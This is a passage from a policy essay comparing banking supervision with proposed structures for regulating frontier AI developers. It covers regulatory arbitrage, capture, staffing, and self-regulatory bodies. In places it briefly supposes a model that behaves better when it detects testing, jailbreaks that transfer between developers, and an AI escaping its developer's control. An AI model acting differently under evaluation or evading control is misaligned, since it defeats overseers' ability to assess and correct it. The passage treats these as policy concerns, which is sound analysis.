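Congress responded to the crisis by abolishing the OTS. It also barred most banks from changing charter while they are under a serious enforcement order, as the *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* explains. Finally, it moved most consumer protection in banking to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose rules apply whichever charter a bank holds. This last reform divided work by objective, which removed a choice that banks had been able to exploit. Banks can still choose their prudential supervisor, and the industry has reason to keep it that way. In Banking Dive's *Making sense of the ‘crazy quilt’ of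 financial regulators*, the analyst Karen Petrou lists opportunities for arbitrage among the reasons that attempts to merge the agencies fail.

### What an AI developer could still choose

A split by objective would give a frontier developer an interest in how officials classify a problem, though it would not let the developer pick its safety regulator. In finance, for example, the insurer AIG sold protection on mortgage securities through credit default swaps, which worked much like insurance. In 2000 New York's insurance department had advised that such a swap was not insurance if the buyer could collect without suffering a loss. AIG therefore did not have to hold the reserves that insurance would have required, and in the financial crisis the government committed about $182 billion to rescuing it.

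Suppose an AI developer discovers that its model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. The developer might call this a quality defect, even if it might then owe some customers a refund, because calling it a safety problem may lead the safety regulator to question every test the model has passed. Conversely, a company with an embarrassing consumer scandal might describe it as a security matter, because a safety regulator would keep the details confidential and a conduct regulator might sue in public. To prevent this, each regulator should be able to open a case on its own reading of the facts, whatever the company called them.

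Companies can also change their legal role. A law may put heavier duties on a company that develops a model than on one that builds a product with it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could use 1.9 × 10²⁶ to modify it and stay below that threshold, although this is almost twice the amount that brings a whole model under California's SB 53.

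A developer could also train models in one subsidiary and sell them through another. California limits this by counting affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large enough for the heaviest duties. It also counts the computing a developer uses to alter an earlier model. Twin peaks helps only if both regulators can oversee the whole corporate group. If the safety regulator covers "developers" and the conduct regulator covers "sellers", the split is by sector, and a company can cross the boundary by reorganising.

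A company can also change its lead regulator by opening an office in another country. Under European data protection law, the authority where a company has its main European establishment usually takes the lead. OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland while Italy's data protection authority was investigating ChatGPT, and in December 2024 the Italian authority passed its file to Ireland's. This isn't evidence that OpenAI was looking for leniency, since companies choose Ireland for many reasons, including taxes and language. The EU prevented this for general-purpose models by giving the AI Office sole charge of them, but it left many other uses of AI to national authorities, which are organised differently in countries such as Ireland and Poland.

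An AI developer has less to gain than a bank from choosing a lenient state. A bank with a state charter gets that state's examiners, and Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks opened in states with lenient examiners. A developer that moved its headquarters from California to Texas would still want customers in California, so California law would probably still apply to it. The developer has more to gain from persuading the federal government to override state laws altogether, and the industry has lobbied for that.

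Internal deployment may be the most serious gap. A conduct regulator's authority usually depends on a product and a customer, and a model used only by the developer's own staff has neither. The regulator could act if the company mistreated personal data or made false public statements about the model, but it would have no obvious reason to ask what the model was doing. Safety laws can have the same gap. The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a developer places a model on the market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

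A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore keep its strongest model internal and sell only weaker ones made with its help. An integrated regulator would have the same problem if its powers began at release. Under either structure, lawmakers can fix this by tying safety duties to training or to a model's abilities. Even then, only the safety side would oversee the internal model.

### Does dividing regulators make them harder to capture?

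A regulator can be captured when its officials hope for jobs in the industry, rely on companies for information, or come to share the companies' outlook. Capture seldom involves bribery, but economists often represent all these forms of it as a payment because a payment is easy to model.

Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that dividing the monitoring of a company among several self-interested regulators can make such deals less harmful. In an invented example, a developer wants to hide a bad test result and a security failure. Hiding only one is worth €10 million to the developer, but hiding both is worth €30 million, because if either fact came out, investigators would look harder.

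A single official who knows both facts can ask for up to €30 million to keep quiet. Suppose instead that two officials each know one fact, and neither knows what the other has found. Each official's silence is worth €20 million to the developer if the other fact stays hidden, but only €10 million if it comes out. An official who wants to be sure the developer will accept can therefore ask for no more than €10 million. Together the two officials get at most €20 million, so the government can keep them honest with smaller rewards.

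Laffont and Martimort state that their result depends on officials making such "safe" offers. The result also depends on officials not knowing each other's secrets, but twin peaks regulators need to share information to avoid losing warnings. Officials who share everything and act together could bargain like a single official. In practice, sharing probably still does more good than harm, since an honest official who can see a colleague's file can notice that something is missing.

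Boyer and Ponce applied this approach to finance in *Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform* (2012). In their model, splitting supervisory powers among several bodies serves the public better than concentrating them in one if capture by bankers is a real concern. This theoretical result about bank supervision does not show that safety and conduct are the right powers to separate, or that the benefit outweighs the cost of running two agencies.

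### The arithmetic of two regulators

Suppose any regulator has a 20% chance of capture. If an integrated regulator is captured, it fails at both safety and conduct. With two regulators whose chances of capture are independent, both are captured 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, but at least one is captured 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time.

Independence is a generous assumption, since a minister close to the industry could pressure both regulators. The last column shows the results if this happens 10% of the time and each regulator's overall risk stays at 20%.

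| Chance of capture | One integrated regulator | Two independent regulators | Two regulators under shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Conduct work | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 4% | 11% |
| At least one | 20% | 36% | 29% |

A split makes it less likely that safety and conduct oversight both fail, but more likely that one of them does. The risk to either one alone is no lower than under a single regulator. A second regulator therefore adds protection only where both can act on the same wrongdoing. If both can investigate an incident, a developer that lies about it escapes only if both are captured. If only the safety regulator can examine how the company protects its model weights, capturing that regulator is enough to avoid scrutiny, as it would be with a single regulator.

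Most of the duties that guard against the worst dangers, such as testing for biological misuse, would fall to the safety regulator alone. A second check on those duties would have to come from another body, such as a testing institute that can publish its conclusions without the safety regulator's approval.

The second body also needs power to act. Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift, answered mainly to the OTS. The FDIC insured its deposits and could review its condition, but could not easily overrule the OTS. In 2008 FDIC officials wanted to lower the thrift's rating, but the OTS resisted and had restricted their access to information. The OTS agreed a week before the thrift failed that September. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the failure largely on delay caused by the two agencies' inconsistent oversight.

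A safety veto over conduct orders creates a similar weakness. If the safety regulator can block the conduct regulator, a developer needs to capture only the safety regulator, and the risk for a wrong that both could catch rises from 4% back to 20%. A time-limited hold on those orders would do less damage.

### Revolving doors

Officials who expect to work for a company may treat it gently, or they may be strict, because companies want to hire people who have shown that they know the rules. Agarwal and colleagues used the online CVs of former state bank examiners to test whether the hope of a job made examiners lenient. If it did, the most lenient states should have sent the most examiners into finance, but they sent fewer than stricter states. The researchers suggest that the lenient states had less capable examiners, whom banks did not want.

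They concluded that corruption, including revolving doors, did not explain the states' leniency. An earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), had given capture by industry as part of the explanation. A comparison of whole states could also miss an individual examiner who did a favour for a future employer.

Three of the same researchers, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, followed bank regulators' careers in more detail in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014). More regulators left for private jobs during booms and during periods of intense enforcement. The departures during intense enforcement fit the idea that strict enforcement makes a regulator's expertise more valuable. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that companies reward officials for being lenient.

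Research outside bank supervision is more mixed. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at America's securities regulator and found that those who later joined law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively. Some of them, including those who went to firms in Washington, showed signs of softer enforcement. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Patent examiners decide many similar cases alone, so favouritism is easier to practise and to detect.

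The evidence does not support a ban on hiring from industry, and an AI safety regulator could hardly staff itself under one. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became head of safety at its American counterpart in 2024. Few other people had their experience. Rules that keep staff off cases involving a recent or likely employer would be more practical. A split would give developers two sets of officials to recruit from, but the safety regulator's staff would be more exposed to the pull of a job with a developer, because someone who can evaluate a frontier model may have only a handful of possible private employers, while a consumer lawyer has hundreds.

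### How AI companies influence policy

The best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), is now somewhat dated. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues governments think about, 13 described direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These counts reflect what the experts thought was happening, and the study does not measure how often companies changed a decision.

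Developers have since spent much more openly on politics. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This disagreement within the industry makes it harder for developers to capture a regulator together. But a company that supports regulation can try to shape the rules to suit its own products.

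Companies can also gain influence while technical rules are being drafted. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had better access than civil society groups to the people writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some of this access is innocent, because officials cannot write workable testing rules without learning how developers test. A regulator with its own laboratory could check what developers told it.

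A split can help large AI companies influence regulators, because they can afford to lobby two bodies while a small charity may struggle to follow even one. But it can also hinder them. A conduct regulator hears regularly from parents, customers and privacy groups, and its public objections can make it harder for the safety regulator to make a quiet concession.

### Is a narrow regulator easier to capture?

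In *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies*, Macey (1992) argued that an agency that regulates a single industry is easier to capture than one that regulates several. The industry cares intensely about the agency's decisions, while nobody else has much reason to pay attention. The agency's importance may also depend on the industry's success. A broad regulator deals with companies whose interests conflict, so no one industry can easily dominate it.

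A frontier safety regulator would oversee very few companies, so it could depend heavily on each one for funding. Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue, which gives some idea of the danger. If five developers paid equal fees to a safety regulator, each would provide 20%. An integrated regulator that also covered thousands of ordinary AI products would answer to a wider range of companies and have more sources of funding.

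This is probably the best capture argument against a split. If specialisation raised the safety regulator's risk of capture from 20% to 30%, the work that only it could do would be more exposed to capture than under an integrated regulator. Two regulators would still do better on wrongs that either could catch. If the conduct regulator's risk stayed at 20% and the two risks were independent, both would be captured only 6% of the time.

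However, a broad agency may also be vulnerable to capture. Its specialists would still work daily with the same five developers, and the agency's heads might defer to those specialists because nobody else understood the tests. A government can also keep a narrow regulator from depending on companies for money by funding it from general taxation, or through a levy set in law that does not fall when the regulator displeases a company.

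A government could give the conduct role to its existing consumer authority, which also oversees airlines, supermarkets and banks. Frontier developers would be a small part of that authority's work, so they would find it hard to capture. But they might also avoid its scrutiny if its staff were too busy with other industries to learn how AI agents work.

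## How far does the comparison with banking hold?

Banks and frontier AI developers are most alike in the features that justify close oversight. Those features are less useful for deciding how many regulators a government needs, and some of the differences matter more for that decision.

### Why governments supervise banks closely

If a bank fails, its shareholders lose no more than they invested, but the failure can stop payments and damage other banks. Shareholders therefore have too little reason to be careful. A frontier developer is in a similar position, because it earns the profit from a powerful model while other people would suffer most of the harm if thieves copied it.

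AI dangers can also spread between companies. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak discovered at one developer may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review.

Harm to outsiders is a good reason to give some public body a safety mandate. It supports splitting oversight only indirectly, because customers' complaints might draw a single regulator's attention away from safety work.

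Banks and developers also know far more about their own risks than officials do. Britain's AISI, for instance, does not receive information about how developers train the leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers it likely that developers will keep this advantage, because some of their know-how is hard to convey even when they must share information. This slightly favours an integrated regulator, since two regulators would each have to extract information from the same company.

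Banking regulators deal with this problem through continuing supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes the same for AI. A law would forbid companies to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports, then ask for more documents or observe internal meetings when something worried them. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also find out about models that a developer used only internally.

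Wills recognises that this much discretion carries risks. Officials may decide arbitrarily or defer to better-paid people in the industry, companies may not know how to comply, and hackers may target the supervisor for its files. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify these risks, and supervision could achieve that goal.

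Safety oversight meets those conditions more easily than conduct oversight does. Anyone can read a misleading advertisement, and a consumer authority can take the company to court without access to its internal discussions. Wills also wants supervisors to concentrate on the most serious risks and leave other matters to other regulators. That favours a split, because an integrated regulator might use its most intrusive powers in ordinary consumer disputes. But some conduct problems are hidden too. A regulator may need a company's own records to find out whether its companion chatbot is making lonely teenagers lonelier.

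### A few developers and thousands of deployers

Only a small share of British financial firms answer to both regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) supervised 1,254 firms in January, of which 686 were deposit-takers and 568 were insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms, 28 times as many, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). It is also the prudential supervisor of around 34,000 firms.

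The imbalance is greater in AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that only a handful of models on the market took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. EU law covers more companies. The AI Office has sent information requests to over 30 providers of general-purpose models, according to the news site Forkast.

The businesses that use AI are far more numerous. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, writes in its annual report that most firms have already adopted it. If he means most of all 35,500 firms, then more than 17,000 companies in one industry in one country use AI, though many may not use frontier models.

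These numbers support a British-style split, with a safety regulator for a few developers and a conduct regulator for everyone. They also make coordination easier, because the heads of the two AI regulators could discuss every frontier developer at a weekly meeting, which would be impossible with 1,254 banks and insurers.

Size is a less reliable guide to danger in AI than in banking. A small credit union cannot bring down the financial system, but a small company can download a powerful open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Thomas would let the supervising agency update the threshold and designate companies that had clearly organised themselves to avoid it. A conduct regulator would also need to recognise when one of the thousands of small companies it oversees had become a safety problem.

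### Looking for a capital ratio

Bank supervisors have a common measure of soundness, the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan for more than a safe one. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the banking system as a whole needed Tier 1 capital, mainly shareholders' money, of around 13% of risk-weighted assets, down from 14%. Experts dispute the right percentage, and banks have found ways to make their ratios look better, but everyone can still use the same measure when they disagree.

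AI has nothing comparable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Models become too capable for the tests, results come without margins of error, and a model can change after certification. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's July warning that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on how much computing power the testers use. A regulator with a small budget might therefore pass a model that a better-funded regulator would fail.

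The FSA neglected the soundness of banks even though its board could check their capital ratios. A combined AI agency would have no equivalent measure of safety, so it could neglect safety even more easily, which strengthens the case for a split.

A safety veto would be riskier in AI than in banking. The PRA can estimate what a compensation order would do to a bank's capital, but an AI safety regulator that wanted to block a conduct order would often have only its experts' opinion to rely on.

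Mehta tries to supply the missing numbers, mainly for models that developers use internally. The proposal adapts six banking tools, most from Basel III, the international rules agreed after the financial crisis.

| Banking tool | Mehta's version for AI | Where the translation is strained |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, isolation and audits for riskier models | Capital pays for losses; testing can only help to prevent them |
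| Stricter rules for banks that could endanger the system | A stricter tier for the most important AI companies | Supervisors know what banks owe one another; nobody has similar data on links between AI developers |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when AI abilities rise quickly | A credit boom lasts years; an AI surge may last weeks |
| Standard public disclosures | Published computing use, test results and incident counts | Investors do not continually reprice a developer's safety risk |
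| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | A developer cannot shut down stolen copies |
| Technical experts in the central bank | AI experts in the regulator | Developers employ much of the talent |

The main risk score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is C × A × R, where C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is a rating from 0 to 1 of how freely the model can act, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry. R is a rating of how many users and other systems the model could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model.

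Suppose a model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, with A at 0.5 and R at 0.1, giving it a score of 2 × 10²⁵. If the developer connects it to many more internal systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold to 10²⁶, and the developer has to tighten its controls.

A and R are relative, closer to rankings than to measurements, so the score can fail to reflect a danger that grows across the whole industry. If every developer gave its agents twice as much freedom, A would stay the same for all of them. Mehta thinks it is appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, but adds separate triggers, such as a model crossing a danger threshold declared in advance.

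Developers would also have a reason to manipulate the scores, as banks have done with risk weights. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank cannot use its own calculation to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. If its own method gives £60 billion and the standard method gives £100 billion, it must use £72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for A and R and would make developers disclose both their own score and the standard one. But a bank's figures start from accounts that an auditor can check, and there are no comparable accounts for an AI model.

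Mehta acknowledges most of these problems, including the risk that ratios and tiers will give false assurance, and treats the scores as estimates to test in a pilot. The scores might help regulators decide which models to examine first, but would be a poor basis for concluding that a model was safe.

### No lender of last resort

When a sound bank runs short of cash, the central bank can lend to it. Mehta points out that there is no equivalent for an AI system that pursues the wrong goals and spreads beyond its developer's control. A model's weights also can't be reliably recalled once they are public. A safety regulator would therefore have to do more of its work before anything had visibly gone wrong. This strengthens the case for protecting its budget, whether or not it is a separate body.

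Some conflicts between the safety and conduct mandates would be milder in AI. In finance, refunds to customers often use money that a firm needs to stay solvent, as they did at DSB. An AI developer that paid huge refunds might also go bankrupt, but bankruptcy would not in itself make its models more dangerous. The safety regulator would mainly need to make sure somebody kept guarding the weights.

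### One model, two mandates

A frontier developer cannot separate safety from conduct as neatly as a bank, which can raise more capital without changing what its branch staff tell customers. The same training shapes how a model answers a worried patient and how it answers someone who wants to make a weapon, and the same filters may determine which questions it refuses.

In an invented example, a developer's filter screens a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people trying to make a weapon.

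| Filter setting | Dangerous questions blocked, out of 10 | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 5,000 |
| Loose | 6 | 500 |

A conduct regulator that hears from nurses and students may want the filter's loose setting, while a safety regulator will probably want the strict one. A better filter might block nine dangerous questions and only 500 harmless ones, but someone would still have to choose how strict to make it.

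Mehta's proposal also mixes safety with conduct. Its Alignment Robustness Score combines how consistently a model refuses requests, follows policies and restrains its use of tools. A model's score could rise because it refuses dangerous requests more reliably, or because it follows the company's customer service policy more closely. Two regulators would want those results reported separately.

Regulators might disagree more often over AI than over banking, and this difference counts most against a split. The PRA did not use its veto over the FCA in 2025/26, according to the FCA's annual report, but two AI regulators might disagree whenever a developer retrained a model. A conduct order that changed the model could also oblige the safety regulator to repeat its tests, and AISI expects the most informative tests to be expensive. An integrated regulator could consider both effects before issuing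 the order.

The problem is limited to orders about how a model behaves, because orders about refunds, advertising and subscription terms don't affect the weights. Two regulators could handle it by consulting each other before either one ordered a developer to retrain a model or change a shared filter.

### Who would do the testing?

The PRA plans to cut about 140 posts this year and will still have a budget for 1,385 staff. The EU's whole AI Office has just over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the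 research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

A regulator that is allowed to hire may still get no suitable applicants. When the AI Office had about 125 staff, it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Britain has done better than the United States at building the capacity to test AI models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent department. In October the government allocated it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026)). The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller.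 *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the Center's budget from $11 million to $28 million.

Pay is part of the difficulty. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The New York Times. American federal salaries go up to around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer.

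Secrecy shrinks the pool further. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the American clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests. According to its *Careers* page, the AI Security Institute offers technical jobs to almost all nationalities, but some roles require vetting. The highest level of vetting usually requires at least ten years' residence in Britain, so a Canadian researcher who moved there might start on some projects soon but wait a decade to join others.

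The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a laboratory with access to every developer's unreleased models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A second laboratory would give spies a second target, and the two regulators would find it hard to share secret findings.

Secrecy is still a reason to have a conduct regulator outside the secure building. The article argues that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies feared and ignored people's worries about things like privacy. A conduct regulator could publish most of its work on those worries.

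### The cost of a second technical staff

For a rough estimate of duplication, suppose an integrated regulator has 100 technical staff, about as many as AISI. After a split, the safety regulator keeps all 100 and the conduct regulator hires additional staff.

The lower pay assumption is $250,000 a person, about AISI's top salary plus its 28.97% pension contribution. That figure is slightly too high, because the contribution applies only to base salary and part of the pay is an allowance. The higher assumption is Thomas's $1 million. Neither includes computing, offices, lawyers or managers.

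| Extra technical staff | Yearly cost at $250,000 each | Yearly cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 10, to interpret the safety regulator's tests | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| 40, about the size of the EU's AI safety unit | $10 million | $40 million |
| 100, a complete second laboratory | $25 million | $100 million |

Even the most expensive case comes to a little over a fifth of the PRA's yearly budget of £347 million. If five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. Repeating expensive tests would raise the total, but a government that took frontier AI as seriously as banking could afford it.

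Finding enough qualified testers would be harder. If a country could recruit only 100, a conduct laboratory that employed 40 would leave the safety regulator with 60. Poland's government made a similar point when it argued for a single commission.

A second team might also add less than its size suggests. Mehta's measure of testing effort, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, multiplies each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access. The illustrative access weights range from 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals to 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. If a fully independent team spends 1,000 hours sending questions, that counts as 200 hours. A second team with the same hours and access would add at most another 200, and Mehta would count fewer if it repeated the first team's tests. Giving the first team full access would add 800 hours without hiring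 anyone.

A conduct regulator seldom needs the same specialists as a safety regulator. To find out how a chatbot treats a 14-year-old, for example, it needs an ordinary account, a child psychologist and enough time. Ten engineers might be enough if it could also ask the safety regulator's laboratory to run particular tests. It would then depend on that laboratory for any work that required security clearance or access to the model's weights, and the law would need to stop the laboratory from always putting those requests last.

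## Which structures have been proposed for frontier AI?

Most of the leading proposals of 2026 are for the United States. Their supporters mainly disagree about how close a safety regulator should be to AI companies and to the president, and they say much less about who should oversee conduct. None of the proposals was originally meant to answer whether there should be one regulator or two.

### A public commission

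In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, proposes that Congress create a commission of perhaps five members. It could investigate AI companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein is undecided about whether it should license companies or be funded by them, and he calls all his notes tentative.

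Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has also called for an independent agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

Sunstein doesn't say who should regulate conduct. The powers he lists would suit either a safety or a conduct mandate, and the agencies he cites as precedents include a safety regulator for nuclear power and a conduct regulator for consumer finance. If Congress gave the commission both mandates, its members would presumably settle conflicts between them by voting. Members of American commissions often publish dissents, so the public would probably learn more about a disagreement than it would from an agency with a single head.

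It would be hard to make an American AI regulator independent of the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to fire commissioners without good cause, although nobody could enforce the promise. The ruling also weakens one American argument for a split, because a president who wanted to protect a developer could dismiss the heads of both regulators.

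### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm must belong to it, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

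In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier developers in April and worked out the details in July. He argues that a developer that spends longer on safety testing releases its models later and loses customers to less careful rivals. Binding rules for every developer would remove that disadvantage. An SRO could also pay engineers market wages, which Congress does not let government agencies do.

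In the July design, any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the SRO. Thomas would let the government supervisor change this threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Technical staff would draft the rules, and separate enforcement staff would examine developers' work from the choice of training data onwards. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor.

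The supervisor would approve every rule and the budget. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the SRO working, since companies would rather draft rules themselves than have officials draft them.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But a new independent governor would need the support of most of the sitting governors in each group. On a board with seven independents and five industry governors, any three from the industry could block a candidate they thought too strict. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but after several rounds of appointments, the board might have only independents the industry was comfortable with.

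Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a looser version of the idea on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

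The standards body would also choose the tests that determine which models count as "frontier", and therefore which companies its rules cover. Hassabis ties the reviews to release, so a developer that kept its best model internal might never face one.

Both designs focus on severe dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Thomas explicitly leaves out copyright and job losses, and Hassabis comes closest to addressing conduct when he suggests watermarks on AI-generated images. Conduct would therefore stay with existing enforcers, such as the FTC and state attorneys general. Neither Thomas nor Hassabis explains what should happen if the new body told developers to keep conversations that the FTC had told them to delete.

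FINRA is a strange model for this, because its rules deal largely with conduct, such as how brokers treat customers and supervise their staff. Its record is weak evidence that an SRO can prevent catastrophes. The American electricity industry's reliability body, another of Thomas's examples, is a closer precedent because it works to prevent blackouts.

### Who should pay the examiners?

The most common objection to an SRO is that the industry would pay for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid agencies to rate their bonds, and an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call issuer-paid ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. They also report concerns about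 "composition drift", in which the public members of a board gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) with compulsory membership would avoid part of the ratings problem, because a developer that disliked its findings could not switch to another organization. But its members would still share an interest in rules that are cheap and easy to meet.

One of Thomas's replies is the independent majority on the board. He would also have the law set a minimum and maximum rate, and collect the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would reduce the influence of any one developer, though it would work less well for Google, which both sells computing power and trains frontier models.

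He also argues that each developer wants its rivals to face scrutiny, so some members will always favour enforcement. That is plausible once a rule exists, but wanting rivals to be scrutinised gives developers little reason to write a strict rule. He replies more generally that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would replace some of this with public procedures. But an SRO could just as easily give companies a second way to influence policy while the lobbying continues.

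In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations (SROs) but thinks they cannot replace public oversight. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a different risk, that the government gradually takes control of an SRO. FINRA still does much of the daily work of regulation, but the SEC increasingly determines its rules and reviews its decisions. Cato considers some of this control justified, because an SRO can fine companies and exclude them from a market.

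The Constitution also requires some government control, since American law does not let a private body impose binding rules without official approval. Law professor Kevin Frazier has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI could meet that requirement. In the paper's abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting AI's dangers.

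Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. He doubts it would, because it has repeatedly granted these advantages to SROs and never to a direct regulator. His argument for an SRO therefore depends heavily on American politics. Britain's AISI has hired well on much lower salaries, so governments elsewhere may not need a private body to attract good testers.

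### What became of the Treasury plan

In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a FINRA-style regulator. The regulator would report to the SEC, which has long supervised self-regulatory organizations but, as Thomas points out, cannot evaluate biological or cyber dangers. Hassabis wanted the watchdog he proposed to open "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

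Officials circulated a draft executive order for an SRO, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

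On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including those three, signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
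4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so for now they are writing the standards for their own audits.

An SRO could not make developers join without an act of Congress. Thomas thinks the president could sponsor a voluntary version in the meantime and require developers to follow its standards if they want government contracts.

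### The FRONTIER Act

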